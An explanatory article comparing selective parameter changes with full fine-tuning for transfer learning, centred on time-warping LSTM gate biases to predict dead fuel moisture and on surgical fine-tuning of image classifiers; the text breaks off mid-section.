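# Changing a few chosen parameters or fine-tuning the whole network: which transfers better to new places and times

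## What is being compared: ways to adapt a trained network, and what generalising means

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one problem as the starting point for a related problem. People use it when the problem they care about, the target task, has little data and a related problem, the source task, has plenty. A network trained on the source task is called a pretrained model. Whoever adapts that model has to decide how much of it to change when training on the new data. This decision matters most when the new data come from a single place over a short time.

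Forecasting the moisture of dead wood is such a case. Wildfire agencies classify dead wood by how fast it responds to the weather. When conditions change, a 10-hour fuel, roughly a stick between a quarter of an inch and an inch thick, takes ten hours to get about 63% of the way to the moisture level at which it would settle. Weather stations across the United States carry automatic sensors for only this class. To measure the moisture of a twig (1-hour fuel) or a log (100-hour or 1,000-hour fuel), somebody has to weigh a sample, dry it in an oven and weigh it again.

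Hirschi, Mandel and Kochanski (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Dead Fuel Moisture Prediction Using Time-Warped Recurrent Neural Networks*, started from a network pretrained on all the 10-hour fuel readings available from the Rocky Mountain region for 2023 and 2024. This source model was evaluated at 151 locations, according to the doctoral thesis behind the paper, *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (Hirschi, 2026). A station that reports every hour yields about 17,500 readings in two years, so the source readings probably run into the millions. The target data came from pine dowels near Slapout, Oklahoma, which a field team weighed up to twice a day in 1996 and 1997. The training year had 704 measurements for 1-hour fuel and 481 for 100-hour fuel. These measurements all come from one site, but fire managers want predictions for the whole country and for future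 summers.

### Ways of changing a pretrained network

A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a number called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error on some examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower that error, and moves it a small step that way.

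Zero-shot use applies the pretrained model to the target without changing it. Full fine-tuning continues training on the target data and lets every parameter change. Freezing is a middle option that keeps some layers at their pretrained values and trains the others. People who adapt image classifiers often freeze the early layers, on the theory that these pick out general features such as edges, and retrain the later ones. The extreme case is last-layer training, which trains only the final layer. One can also freeze the output stage and retrain the early layers.

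Early stopping limits how long training runs. The modeller sets aside part of the target data as a validation set, checks the error on it after each pass through the training data, and stops once that error has not improved for a chosen number of passes. The adapted model keeps the parameters from the pass with the lowest validation error. Most fine-tuning on small datasets uses some version of this, whichever layers are trained.

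Selective methods change particular parameters within the layers. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) says these parameters are chosen for their functional role or estimated importance, and gives the example of BitFit, which trains only the biases. Time-warping, the method Hirschi proposes, is also selective. It applies to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which carry a memory forward from one time step to the next. A forget gate controls how much of the old memory survives each step, and an input gate controls how much new information enters. Time-warping adds one number to every forget-gate bias and another to every input-gate bias, and leaves everything else unchanged. Hirschi chose those biases from a mathematical argument about fast and slow systems, before fitting anything to the target data, so they are theory-chosen parameters.

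Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters rather than a selection of the network's existing ones, though it is easy to mistake for a selective method. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to reduce the computing resources needed to adapt large language models. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA keeps W₀ fixed, trains a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is small, and makes predictions with W₀ + BA. This requires training r(d + k) values instead of the dk in the full matrix. With 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions as typical, LoRA trains 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million.

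But the product BA has the same shape as W₀ and generally has no zero entries. The matrix that produces the predictions therefore differs from the pretrained one in all 16.8 million entries, even though the stored W₀ is unchanged. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes LoRA, which constrains the form of an update, from selection, which constrains its location.

### Three senses of a small change

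The LoRA example shows why calling an adaptation "light" is not enough. If θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters and θ₁ is the list after adaptation, the change is Δ = θ₁ − θ₀. Three separate quantities describe its size.

The number of parameters changed is the number of nonzero entries in Δ; all other parameters keep their pretrained values. Parameter-sparse transfer changes only a small share of the total. Unlike LoRA, time-warping is parameter-sparse, and it leaves the weights for latitude, longitude and elevation as they were learned from the large source dataset.

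The number of fitted values can be much smaller. These are the values estimated from the target data, and they determine Δ. Time-warping fits two. The number of fitted values affects the risk of overfitting, in which a flexible model matches accidents of a small dataset that will not recur elsewhere. A model cannot memorise 704 moisture readings by adjusting two values, but it could by adjusting several thousand.

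Distance moved is the length of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, describe methods that keep parameters close to a set point, on the assumption that this will reduce overfitting. They also point out that a small target dataset produces far fewer updates than pretraining did, which limits the distance moved even without an explicit rule. Early stopping can also keep the distance short while every parameter in the network changes.

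These measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Over 100 repetitions with 1-hour fuel, the shifts that Hirschi fitted averaged −1.31 for the forget gate and +1.82 for the input gate. Applied to 64 units each, shifts of that size move the network a distance of √(64 × 1.31² + 64 × 1.82²), or about 17.9. Full fine-tuning that changed each of the network's 21,825 parameters by 0.01 would move it only 1.5, so the two-number method makes the larger change by distance. Distance also does not translate directly into different predictions, since some parameters affect the output far more than others.

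### The counts for one network

The fuel moisture network takes ten inputs: two equilibrium moisture levels derived from temperature and humidity, solar radiation, wind speed, rain, hour of day, day of year, elevation, longitude and latitude. They feed an LSTM layer of 64 units. Each unit performs four calculations, one for each of its three gates (forget, input and output) and one for the candidate value it may add to memory. Every calculation needs 10 weights for the inputs, 64 for the layer's own outputs at the previous hour, and one bias. The layer therefore has

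4 × 64 × (10 + 64 + 1) = 19,200 parameters.

Two dense layers follow it, and each of their units connects to every unit of the layer before. The first has 32 units and 64 × 32 + 32 = 2,080 parameters, the second has 16 units and 32 × 16 + 16 = 528 parameters, and the single output unit has 17. The whole network has 21,825 parameters.

| Adaptation | Parameters that can change | Share of network | Fitted numbers |
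|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Last layer only | 17 | 0.1% | 17 |
| Time-warping | 128 | 0.6% | 2 |
| All biases (BitFit) | 305 | 1.4% | 305 |
| LSTM layer frozen | 2,625 | 12% | 2,625 |
| LoRA with r = 2 on the LSTM's recurrent weights | 16,384 | 75% | 640 |
| Dense and output layers frozen | 19,200 | 88% | 19,200 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21,825 | 100% | 21,825 |

Hirschi tested time-warping, both kinds of freezing and full fine-tuning on the scarce fuel classes. The rows for last-layer training, BitFit and LoRA show parameter counts calculated for the same network. "Freezing" is a poor guide to how many parameters are trained, since it can leave either an eighth or seven eighths of this network trainable. Even with the LSTM layer frozen, training adjusts 2,625 parameters using 704 readings of 1-hour fuel. Full fine-tuning adjusts 31 parameters per reading.

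### New places, later times

Adaptation lowers a model's average error on the available target readings, but a forecaster cares about its average error wherever and whenever it will run. Part of the gap between these two errors comes from having few readings, and more readings from the same site would shrink it. The rest comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it is used on. Another thousand readings from Slapout would do little to reduce that part. Four kinds of test measure these gaps, and some are much harder than others.

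The easiest test keeps the same place and period and holds back readings at random. Two dowel measurements taken half a day apart often follow the same rainstorm, so a model that has memorised the storm will score well on the held-out reading. Testing at the same place in a later period removes that advantage. The Slapout comparison does this, with training data that end in March 1997 and a test that runs from mid-August to the end of December. A test at a new place in the same period checks whether what the model learned holds beyond its training site, though nearby stations share much of the same season's weather. The hardest test combines a new place with a later period. Hirschi and co-workers tested the source model this way, training it on 2023 data and scoring its 2024 forecasts at stations withheld from training. The adapted models could not be tested this way because the target data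 had only one site.

A model that does well on one test need not do well on another, and elevation shows why. At a single site, elevation is a constant, e. Inside a unit, elevation and the bias together contribute w·e + b, where w is the weight on elevation and b is the bias. If the site needs a correction, plain gradient descent changes b by some amount s and w by s·e, because the two gradients differ only by the factor e. The correction at the site is then s(e² + 1), and at a place with elevation e′ it is s(e·e′ + 1). If the rescaled elevation is 1 at the first site and 3 at the second, the second receives twice the correction, although nothing about the wood explains the difference. At a site with elevation −1, the correction is zero. Later readings from the original site can't reveal this error, because e never changes there, so a model can be the most accurate in every comparison at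 Slapout and still be wrong in the mountains.

Conversely, a method that adjusts only two numbers may do worse than full fine-tuning at the adaptation site because it cannot match a real peculiarity there, such as unusual exposure to wind. Missing that peculiarity does not reduce its accuracy in places that lack it, but if all twigs share the peculiarity, the method does worse everywhere.

### Scoring the predictions

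The experiments repeatedly use mean error and root mean squared error (RMSE). Mean error is the average of observed minus predicted values, so a positive value means that the model predicts too low on average. The fuel moisture studies call this "bias", which is unrelated to a network's bias parameters. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference, and gives a typical error in the units of the quantity, here percentage points of moisture. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. This split is useful when a model is moved to a new place, where it may follow every rise and fall correctly but still predict consistently too high or too low.

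R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observations. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average of the test data scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. R² values from different sites are not directly comparable, because each depends on the variance of that site's test data. An RMSE of 3 points gives an R² of 0.75 where moisture has a standard deviation of 6 points, but 0.44 where the standard deviation is 4.

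### The positions

Hirschi and colleagues hypothesise that two fitted numbers that shift parameters chosen from theory may carry over to new locations and times more robustly than thousands of parameters fitted at one location. The argument for fine-tuning most of the weights starts from doubt that anyone can tell in advance which parameters account for the difference between two tasks. Intermediate methods retrain either one layer suited to the kind of change or a small subset of parameters picked by a fixed rule or from the target data.

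## The case for a few parameters chosen by theory: changing the speed of an LSTM

The argument for time-warping starts from how wood dries. The simplest models of dead fuel use the same equation for a twig and a log exposed to the same weather, with a constant that makes the twig respond faster. If a network trained on 10-hour fuel has learned something close to that equation, adapting it to twigs or logs should only require changing the parameters that set its speed. Hirschi identifies these parameters in an idealised LSTM and proves that changing them alone is enough.

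### The time-lag model

Let m be the moisture of a piece of wood and X the equilibrium moisture, the level at which the wood would settle if the present temperature and humidity lasted. In the time-lag model, m moves towards X at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

dm/dt = (X − m)/τ.

The constant τ is the time lag in hours, so it is 10 for a 10-hour fuel. While X stays constant, the gap shrinks exponentially, and a fraction e^(−t/τ) of it remains after t hours. After τ hours 37% remains, so the gap has shrunk by the 63% used to define the fuel classes.

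Weather data usually arrive once an hour, so modellers treat X as constant within each hour. One hour then leaves a fraction a = e^(−1/τ) of the gap, and the equation becomes

m_t = a·m_(t−1) + (1 − a)·X_t.

The new moisture is a weighted average of the old moisture and the current equilibrium, with weight a on the old moisture. For 10-hour fuel, a is 0.905. If wood at 20% moisture meets air with an equilibrium of 10%, then after an hour a 1-hour twig is at 13.68%, a 10-hour stick is at 19.05%, and a 1,000-hour log is at 19.99%.

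Now speed up the wood by a factor γ, so that it does in one hour what used to take γ hours. The fraction of the gap left after an hour is a multiplied by itself γ times, and the equation becomes

m_t = a^γ·m_(t−1) + (1 − a^γ)·X_t.

The new time lag is τ/γ, so the wood responds faster when γ is above 1 and slower when γ is below 1. (One passage of Hirschi's thesis reverses this meaning, but the proofs use it as given here.) The timing of the weather doesn't change. A sped-up stick still goes through one night every 24 hours, but it follows the night's damp air more closely.

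### The gates of an LSTM

An LSTM has the same kind of update at its centre. Every hour the layer receives a list of inputs x_t and its own outputs from the previous hour, h_(t−1). Each unit also has a cell state c, which serves as its long-term memory. The layer computes six quantities:

| Quantity | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_xf·x_t + W_hf·h_(t−1) + b_f) | Share of the old cell state that the unit keeps |
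| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_xi·x_t + W_hi·h_(t−1) + b_i) | Share of the candidate that the unit adds |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_xg·x_t + W_hg·h_(t−1) + b_g) | Proposed new content for the cell state |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_xo·x_t + W_ho·h_(t−1) + b_o) | Share of the cell state that the unit passes on |
| Cell state | c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t | Long-term memory |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t) | The unit's output |

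The W's are weight matrices and the b's are biases. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each gate sets the fraction of a signal that passes through. The tanh function keeps values between −1 and 1. Despite its name, a forget gate with a value near 1 makes the unit forget almost nothing.

The cell-state equation has the same form as the hourly time-lag equation, and the two are identical if f is always a, i is always 1 − a and g is the equilibrium moisture X. A gate stays at a chosen value p if all its weights are zero and its bias is logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), because the logit is the inverse of the sigmoid.

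### An LSTM unit built by hand

Before turning to the LSTM, Hirschi considers a simpler recurrent unit, which has a single state and no gates. Proposition 1 covers such a unit with a linear activation, which outputs the weighted sum unchanged. If the unit has weight a on its previous state, weight 1 − a on the input and no bias, it exactly reproduces the time-lag system for input sequences of any length. Under Proposition 2, replacing the two weights with a^γ and 1 − a^γ exactly reproduces the sped-up or slowed system. Both results follow almost immediately, since a linear unit with those weights is the time-lag equation.

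Proposition 4 does the same for a single LSTM unit. All three gates have zero weights, so they stay constant. The forget bias is logit(a), the input bias is logit(1 − a), and the candidate copies the input. (The journal-style paper by Hirschi and colleagues gives the biases as a and 1 − a, but the biases pass through the sigmoid, so the thesis's logits are correct.) If the cell state starts at the wood's initial moisture, it equals the moisture at every later hour.

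The unit's output is the cell state multiplied by the output gate o, which introduces a small error because o is a sigmoid and never quite reaches 1. If the inputs and the starting value are at most M in size, so is the cell state, because it is a weighted average of them. The error is therefore at most (1 − o)·M. Setting the output bias above logit(1 − ε/M) keeps the error below any chosen tolerance ε, which is the sense in which the unit matches the system "to any accuracy".

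The unit can be time-warped by changing only its forget and input biases. By Proposition 5, setting the forget bias to logit(a^γ) and the input bias to logit(1 − a^γ) makes the unit follow the system running γ times as fast, with the same bound on the error. The change of speed adds no error because the cell state follows the new system exactly.

These results depend on strong assumptions: a single unit with one input, weights set by hand, and linear functions in the two places where an ordinary LSTM uses tanh. For the simpler recurrent unit, Hirschi also shows that tanh does little harm if one scales the data down to the range where tanh is almost linear, but the thesis has no matching proof for an LSTM with tanh.

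Hirschi tested the formulas on Newton's law of cooling, which is the time-lag equation with temperature in place of moisture. An object starts at 50 degrees in surroundings at 20 degrees and cools for 50 time steps. Ten versions had cooling constants k (the equivalent of 1/τ) from 0.05 to 0.5. Hirschi built an LSTM unit for k = 0.5, then changed its two biases by formula for the slower versions. With M = 50 and an output bias of 10, the theoretical limit on the error was 0.003 degrees, and the largest error was about 0.0022.

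That figure comes almost entirely from the output gate. With a bias of 10, the gate holds back 0.0045% of the cell state. After one step of the slowest cooling, the object is still at 48.5 degrees, so the error is 0.0022 degrees. The simulation therefore confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but it involved no training, so it doesn't show how a network with learned weights would respond to the same change.

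### From 10 hours to 1, 100 and 1,000

A hand-built unit that models 10-hour fuel has a = e^(−0.1) = 0.905. Its forget bias is ln(0.905/0.095) = 2.25, and its input bias is −2.25 because logit(1 − a) = −logit(a). The formulas then give the shifts that would make this unit model any other fuel.

| Fuel | γ | Weight on the previous hour | Forget bias | Shift in forget bias | Shift in input bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
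| 1-hour | 10 | 0.368 | −0.54 | −2.79 | +2.79 |
| 10-hour | 1 | 0.905 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50-hour | 0.2 | 0.980 | 3.90 | +1.65 | −1.65 |
| 100-hour | 0.1 | 0.990 | 4.60 | +2.35 | −2.35 |
| 1,000-hour | 0.01 | 0.999 | 6.91 | +4.66 | −4.66 |

Hirschi mentions 50-hour fuel, which is not a standard class, as a size for which no data exist, and hopes eventually to predict such fuels without fitting anything. This is already possible in the idealised case, where the lag alone determines both shifts. The methods that retrain weights on target data offer no comparable way to predict an unmeasured fuel.

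The forget bias also equals −ln(e^(1/τ) − 1), which is close to ln τ when the lag is many hours long, so each tenfold slowdown requires roughly the same shift, about ln 10 = 2.3. Going from 10 hours to 1 requires a larger shift because a twig with a 1-hour lag closes most of its gap within a single time step.

### Two numbers for 64 units

Nobody can calculate the right shifts for the fuel moisture network, because its 64 LSTM units have learned weights. Hirschi therefore keeps the form of the change but fits the two shifts to data, α_f for the forget biases and α_i for the input biases. The shifts are added because multiplying a bias of zero would leave it unchanged.

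To choose the two numbers, Hirschi tried 25 evenly spaced values between −5 and 5 for each, which makes 625 pairs. Hirschi ran the shifted network on the Slapout weather with each pair and kept the pair whose predictions had the lowest RMSE against the dowel measurements. The search involves no gradient training, so it needs no separate validation set to decide when to stop. Hirschi could therefore use the training and validation periods together, with 962 readings for 1-hour fuel. The search ran separately for each fuel class. It is fairly coarse, because neighbouring grid values are 0.42 apart and one such step changes a long lag in the idealised unit by a factor of about 1.5.

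The theory has one unknown, γ, and the algorithm fits two. The difference matters. When the gates are constant and the candidate holds steady at g, the cell state settles where c = f·c + i·g, which gives

c = g·i/(1 − f).

In the hand-built unit, i = 1 − f, so the cell settles at g whatever its speed. Raising f from 0.905 to 0.990 slows the unit to a 100-hour lag, but if i stays at 0.095, the cell settles at 9.6 times g. Lowering the input bias by an amount that the theory determines prevents this.

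Hirschi's search varies the two shifts independently, so it can change both the level at which a unit settles and how fast it gets there. This helps if the fuel classes differ in their typical moisture, but it also means that a good fit doesn't by itself show that the classes differ only in speed.

Hirschi considers more elaborate versions, in which the shifts differ between units or change over time, and leaves them for later work.

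### What survives in a trained network

An ordinary trained LSTM violates every assumption of the proofs. Its gates respond to rain, humidity and the hour of the day, and each of the 64 units receives the outputs of all the others. It also uses tanh in both places where the proofs removed it. Two dense layers, with weights fitted to 10-hour fuel, then turn the units' outputs into a prediction. Hirschi and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not cover such a network and use them only to motivate shifting these particular biases.

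However, there is a further reason to expect a uniform shift to act on speed even there. Let p be the sum inside a unit's forget gate at some hour, including the weather, previous outputs and bias. The gate's odds, f/(1 − f), equal e^p, so adding α_f to the bias multiplies them by e^(α_f), regardless of the weather or the unit. For a unit with a long memory, the odds are close to its time lag in hours (9.5 for a lag of 10), so a single shift multiplies all the long lags by nearly the same factor.

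A uniform forget shift should work better for slowing an LSTM down than for speeding it up. With constant gates, slowing units with lags of 3.6, 10 and 100 hours tenfold takes forget shifts of +2.43, +2.35 and +2.31, so one number can serve all three. Speeding the same units up tenfold takes shifts of −3.85, −2.79 and −2.35, which no single number fits well. In a real network, the previous outputs also change after the shift, which could alter the result.

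Training produces very different biases from those of the hand-built unit. Hirschi trained the 10-hour network 100 times and found an average forget bias of 1.14 and an average input bias of 0.11, compared with 2.25 and −2.25 in the hand-built unit. By itself, a forget bias of 1.14 would make a unit keep 76% of its memory each hour, a lag of only 3.6 hours. The network may still respond at the right speed because the weights also contribute to the gates, but one cannot infer its time lag from the biases.

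The average biases varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.08. Hirschi takes this as a sign that training finds a stable structure for the shifts to act on. But Keras, the software used for the network, starts forget biases at 1 and input biases at 0 by default. If Hirschi kept that default, the biases ended close to where they began, and their consistency is weak evidence of what the network learned.

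### Earlier work on gates and time scales

The link between gates and speed predates time-warping. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derived gates from the requirement that a recurrent network should cope with sped-up or slowed-down sequences. To do so, the network needs a learnable quantity that sets its local rate of change, and a gate is such a quantity.

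They used the result to choose gate biases before training, a method they called chrono initialisation. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) gives each forget bias as the logarithm of a random number between 1 and T_max − 1, where T_max is the longest span, in time steps, that the network should remember. The input bias is the negative of the forget bias. For a span of 10 steps, the largest forget bias is ln 9 = 2.20, close to the 2.25 in Hirschi's construction for a 10-hour lag.

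The opposite signs have the same purpose in both methods. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) points out that they make each unit's forget and input gates add up to 1 when the hidden state is zero and no input arrives. A standard LSTM has no such constraint, and chrono initialisation imposes it only at the start, after which training can move the two biases independently.

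Quax, D'Asaro and van Gerven (2020), in *Adaptive time scales in recurrent neural networks*, made speed an explicit parameter. Their units have rate constants that control how quickly the internal state and the output follow their inputs, and training adjusts these constants along with the weights. They generated 500 short sequences from networks whose constants they knew. The trained networks recovered the constants and predicted the data better than networks with the usual fixed constants. This is good evidence that a recurrent network can represent speed separately from the rest of what it learns. But the weights in these networks were trained together with a dedicated speed parameter, whereas Hirschi's method changes the speed of an already trained network that was built without one.

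The most relevant study for that purpose, Ohno and Kumagai's *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies* (2021), is less encouraging. It examined when a forget gate sets a network's time scale. The usual argument assumes that inputs stop at some point and ignores the recurrent weights. Under those conditions, the memory of a unit whose forget gate is constant at f shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln f steps. But real networks keep receiving inputs, and information can also survive by passing from unit to unit through the recurrent weights. Ohno and Kumagai therefore examined how strongly a small change in an earlier state affects a later one. They argue that the forget gate does represent the time scale if this influence fades exponentially with distance in time.

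They checked for exponential fading by tracking gradients, which measure how much the inputs at each step affect the final error. In LSTMs that classified handwritten digits and recordings of human activity, the gradients faded exponentially before training but not after.

This finding supports chrono initialisation, which requires the interpretation to hold only when training begins. Time-warping requires it to hold after training, so although Hirschi and colleagues cite Ohno and Kumagai among the reasons for targeting the gate biases, the support for a trained network is conditional at best. The condition may be more likely to hold for fuel moisture than for digit recognition. A classifier has to carry evidence from the start of a sequence to the end, whereas a stick's moisture no longer reflects last month's weather, so a network that models it well is somewhat likely to forget old inputs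 too. The same gradient check on the trained 10-hour network would show whether the condition holds there.

### Why the change might carry over to other places

The physical premise is also the best argument that two numbers fitted in Oklahoma could work in Colorado. If a twig responds ten times as fast as a 10-hour stick because of its thickness, it should do so in both states, and a single site is enough to estimate the factor. Because the parameters were chosen from theory, quirks of the Slapout record could affect only the sizes of the two shifts.

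Shifting the gate biases protects what the network has learned about geography. Latitude, longitude and elevation enter the forget gate through the sum p. If a mountain station has twice the forget odds of a station on the plains, it still has twice the odds after the shift, as long as the other terms in the sum stay the same. Fine-tuning on one site doesn't give this protection, because it can alter the weight on elevation. Hirschi and colleagues grant that shifting the biases could still damage the network's predictions across space. For example, it might do so through the dense layers, which receive cell outputs of a different size and rhythm from those they were trained on.

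This approach depends on the fuel classes differing mainly in speed, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Hirschi describes an operational time-lag model, from the wildfire simulator WRF-SFIRE, that uses the fuel's own lag only in dry weather. When it rains, the wood moves towards saturation with a separate time constant of 14 hours. The Nelson model, the physics-based standard in the United States, represents different fuels by changing the radius of the stick, but its users also calibrate some other parameters separately for each class. Hirschi notes in the thesis that small and large sticks have different surface areas and should respond differently to wind and rain.

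The Slapout measurements also suggest that changing the speed alone is not enough. In the time-lag model, fuels that share the same equilibrium have the same long-run average moisture, because speed affects only how far they swing around it. The 10-hour dowels averaged 15.0% over the study and the 1,000-hour dowels 11.4%. The field team measured the large dowels less often and measured nothing in the rain, so the two averages are not strictly comparable, but sampling would have to explain a gap of more than three and a half points. If the gap is real, a pure change of speed cannot produce it, but the two independent shifts can, by changing the level at which the units settle. If the gap comes from the thickness of the wood, it should appear elsewhere too, but if it comes from Slapout's weather in 1996 and 1997, correcting for it would make the adapted network wrong in other places.

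## Matching the layer to the kind of change

Hirschi could choose the gate biases in advance because a simple equation describes how wood dries. Most problems have no such equation, but one can still work out roughly how the source and target tasks differ, find the layers that handle that difference, and retrain them freely on the target data. Those layers may not be the last ones, although *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) describes tuning only the last layers as common practice. If the new task differs in its raw inputs, tuning only the last layers changes the wrong part of the network.

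### One change in the world, one change in the model

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) draws on research on causality to explain why we might expect a local difference. It treats the process behind a dataset as a set of mechanisms, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes. Under the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about another. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis adds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

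One example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, but their terrain differs. If we describe the data with a distribution of altitudes and a rule that gives temperature from altitude, only the distribution differs between the countries. Both parts differ if we instead use a distribution of temperatures and a rule that gives altitude from temperature.

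The backward rule, which predicts altitude from temperature, can differ between two countries even when the physics is the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that temperature in both countries falls by 6.5 degrees per kilometre of altitude, with a random spread of 2 degrees around that line. If station altitudes in the first country have a standard deviation of 300 metres, the best linear estimate of a station's altitude rises by 75 metres for each degree colder the station is. If the standard deviation in the second country is 800 metres, the estimate rises by 134 metres per degree.

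*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a model that follows the causal division needs to change only some of its parts to adapt, while a model divided differently needs fine-tuning throughout.

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) compares how many parameters two models must re-estimate after a change. Suppose A causes B, and each can take N values. If only the distribution of A changes, a model that runs from A to B must re-estimate N − 1 parameters, while a model that runs from B to A must re-estimate all N² − 1. With ten values, that is 9 parameters against 99. The paper also proves that a module has an expected gradient of zero if the model learned it correctly and its mechanism has not changed. On average, then, training does not move such modules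 even if they aren't frozen. But the gradient from a few examples can be far from its average, and freezing removes that noise. In 10,000 simulated runs with ten values, the A-to-B model typically adapted faster, and its lead was greatest within the first 10 to 20 examples.

The counting argument is incomplete, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. Bounds on how fast stochastic gradient descent learns typically depend on the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, not on how many parameters have to move. When the cause changes, the causal model has the advantage on both measures. For variables with K values, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the backward model as for the causal model. When the mechanism of the effect changes, the causal model's parameters may still have to move a long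 way even though only one mechanism changed, and the backward model can start closer to its optimum. In simulations of this case with 20 values, the backward model adapted faster under one of the two ways of generating the data.

All these models had the causal division built in. An ordinary neural network learns whatever internal arrangement lowers its error, so only experiments can show whether its layers correspond to mechanisms in the world.

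### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, ran such experiments on image classifiers. Their method retrains one contiguous group of layers and freezes everything else. They applied it to three kinds of change:

- **Changed inputs.** The target images are corrupted versions of the source images, with severe noise, blur or frost, for example. The sources were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet.
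- **Changed subgroups.** The classes stay the same but their members differ. "Vegetables", for instance, covers different vegetables in the source and the target.
- **Changed outputs.** In CIFAR-Flip, the label y becomes 9 − y. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the source data contain a misleading correlation, such as 95% of water birds appearing in front of water, and the target data are balanced.

Each network had three or four blocks of convolutional layers, which scan an image with small grids of weights called kernels, followed by one final layer. The target data for tuning ranged from 400 images for Waterbirds and CelebA to 5,000 for corrupted ImageNet. Lee and colleagues used early stopping throughout and averaged results over three runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on other images from the target distribution.

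| Target data | Best part to tune | No adaptation | Best part only | All parameters | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 | 81.4 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Living-17 (subgroups) | Middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (subgroups) | Middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 87.7 |
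| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

The next part of this section explains Auto-RGN, an automatic method. Tuning only the best part of the network beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, by an average of 2.8 points. The gain was 7.9 points on CIFAR-Flip, where only the labels change, but the 0.4-point gain on Living-17 is within the margin of error. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the number of target images grew.

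Two further datasets contained natural shifts. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from five hospitals, and Lee and colleagues tuned a transformer network on 100 images from a hospital absent from the source data. Tuning only the first layer, called the embedding layer, gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for all parameters and 90.1% for the last layer. They attribute this to differences in lighting between hospitals. FMoW consists of satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Tuning the last three blocks on one African image of each type gave 44.9% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for all parameters and 36.9% for the last layer.

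These gains depended on how the network was trained. With a different optimiser, AdamW, the hospital model scored 96.2% before any tuning, higher than the best tuned version had reached with the original optimiser. Tuning the embedding layer then gave 96.9% and full fine-tuning 96.4%. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning became unstable and cut accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while tuning the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. With a larger transformer, full fine-tuning was stable and scored 52.9%, compared with 52.4% for the last three blocks, a difference well within the variation between runs. The choice of layer seems to matter less when the starting model is better.

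The source model was not trained on images from the hospital, but the images for tuning and testing both came from there. The satellite images for tuning and testing also all came from Africa. The results therefore measure how well a model adapts to a place using little data, and do not show whether the adapted model would work elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues also created shifts in known locations by adding noise to the weights of one part of a trained network. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the noise was anywhere else, full fine-tuning came within one percentage point of the best choice. Retraining the third block also repaired noise in the last layer as well as retraining the last layer did. Retraining one block can evidently compensate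 for a fault in a later layer, so good results from tuning a layer don't prove that the shift is located there.

Freezing mattered most when a network adapted to corrupted ImageNet pictures without labels, one image at a time. When the network kept its updates from image to image, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% if all parameters could change, but rose to 49.0% if only the first block could. When the network returned to its pretrained weights after every image, adapting all parameters was slightly better than adapting only the first block, at 47.8% against 46.7%. The drop to 1.8% therefore came from errors that accumulated over time.

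### Why the right layer can beat the whole network

To explain these results, Lee and colleagues analysed a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx). The matrix B holds the first-layer weights, the vector v holds the last-layer weights, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an invertible matrix A distorts each source input x into a target input Ax, and the labels stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion exactly. Changing v alone may not work, because the frozen first layer can discard information that the label depends on.

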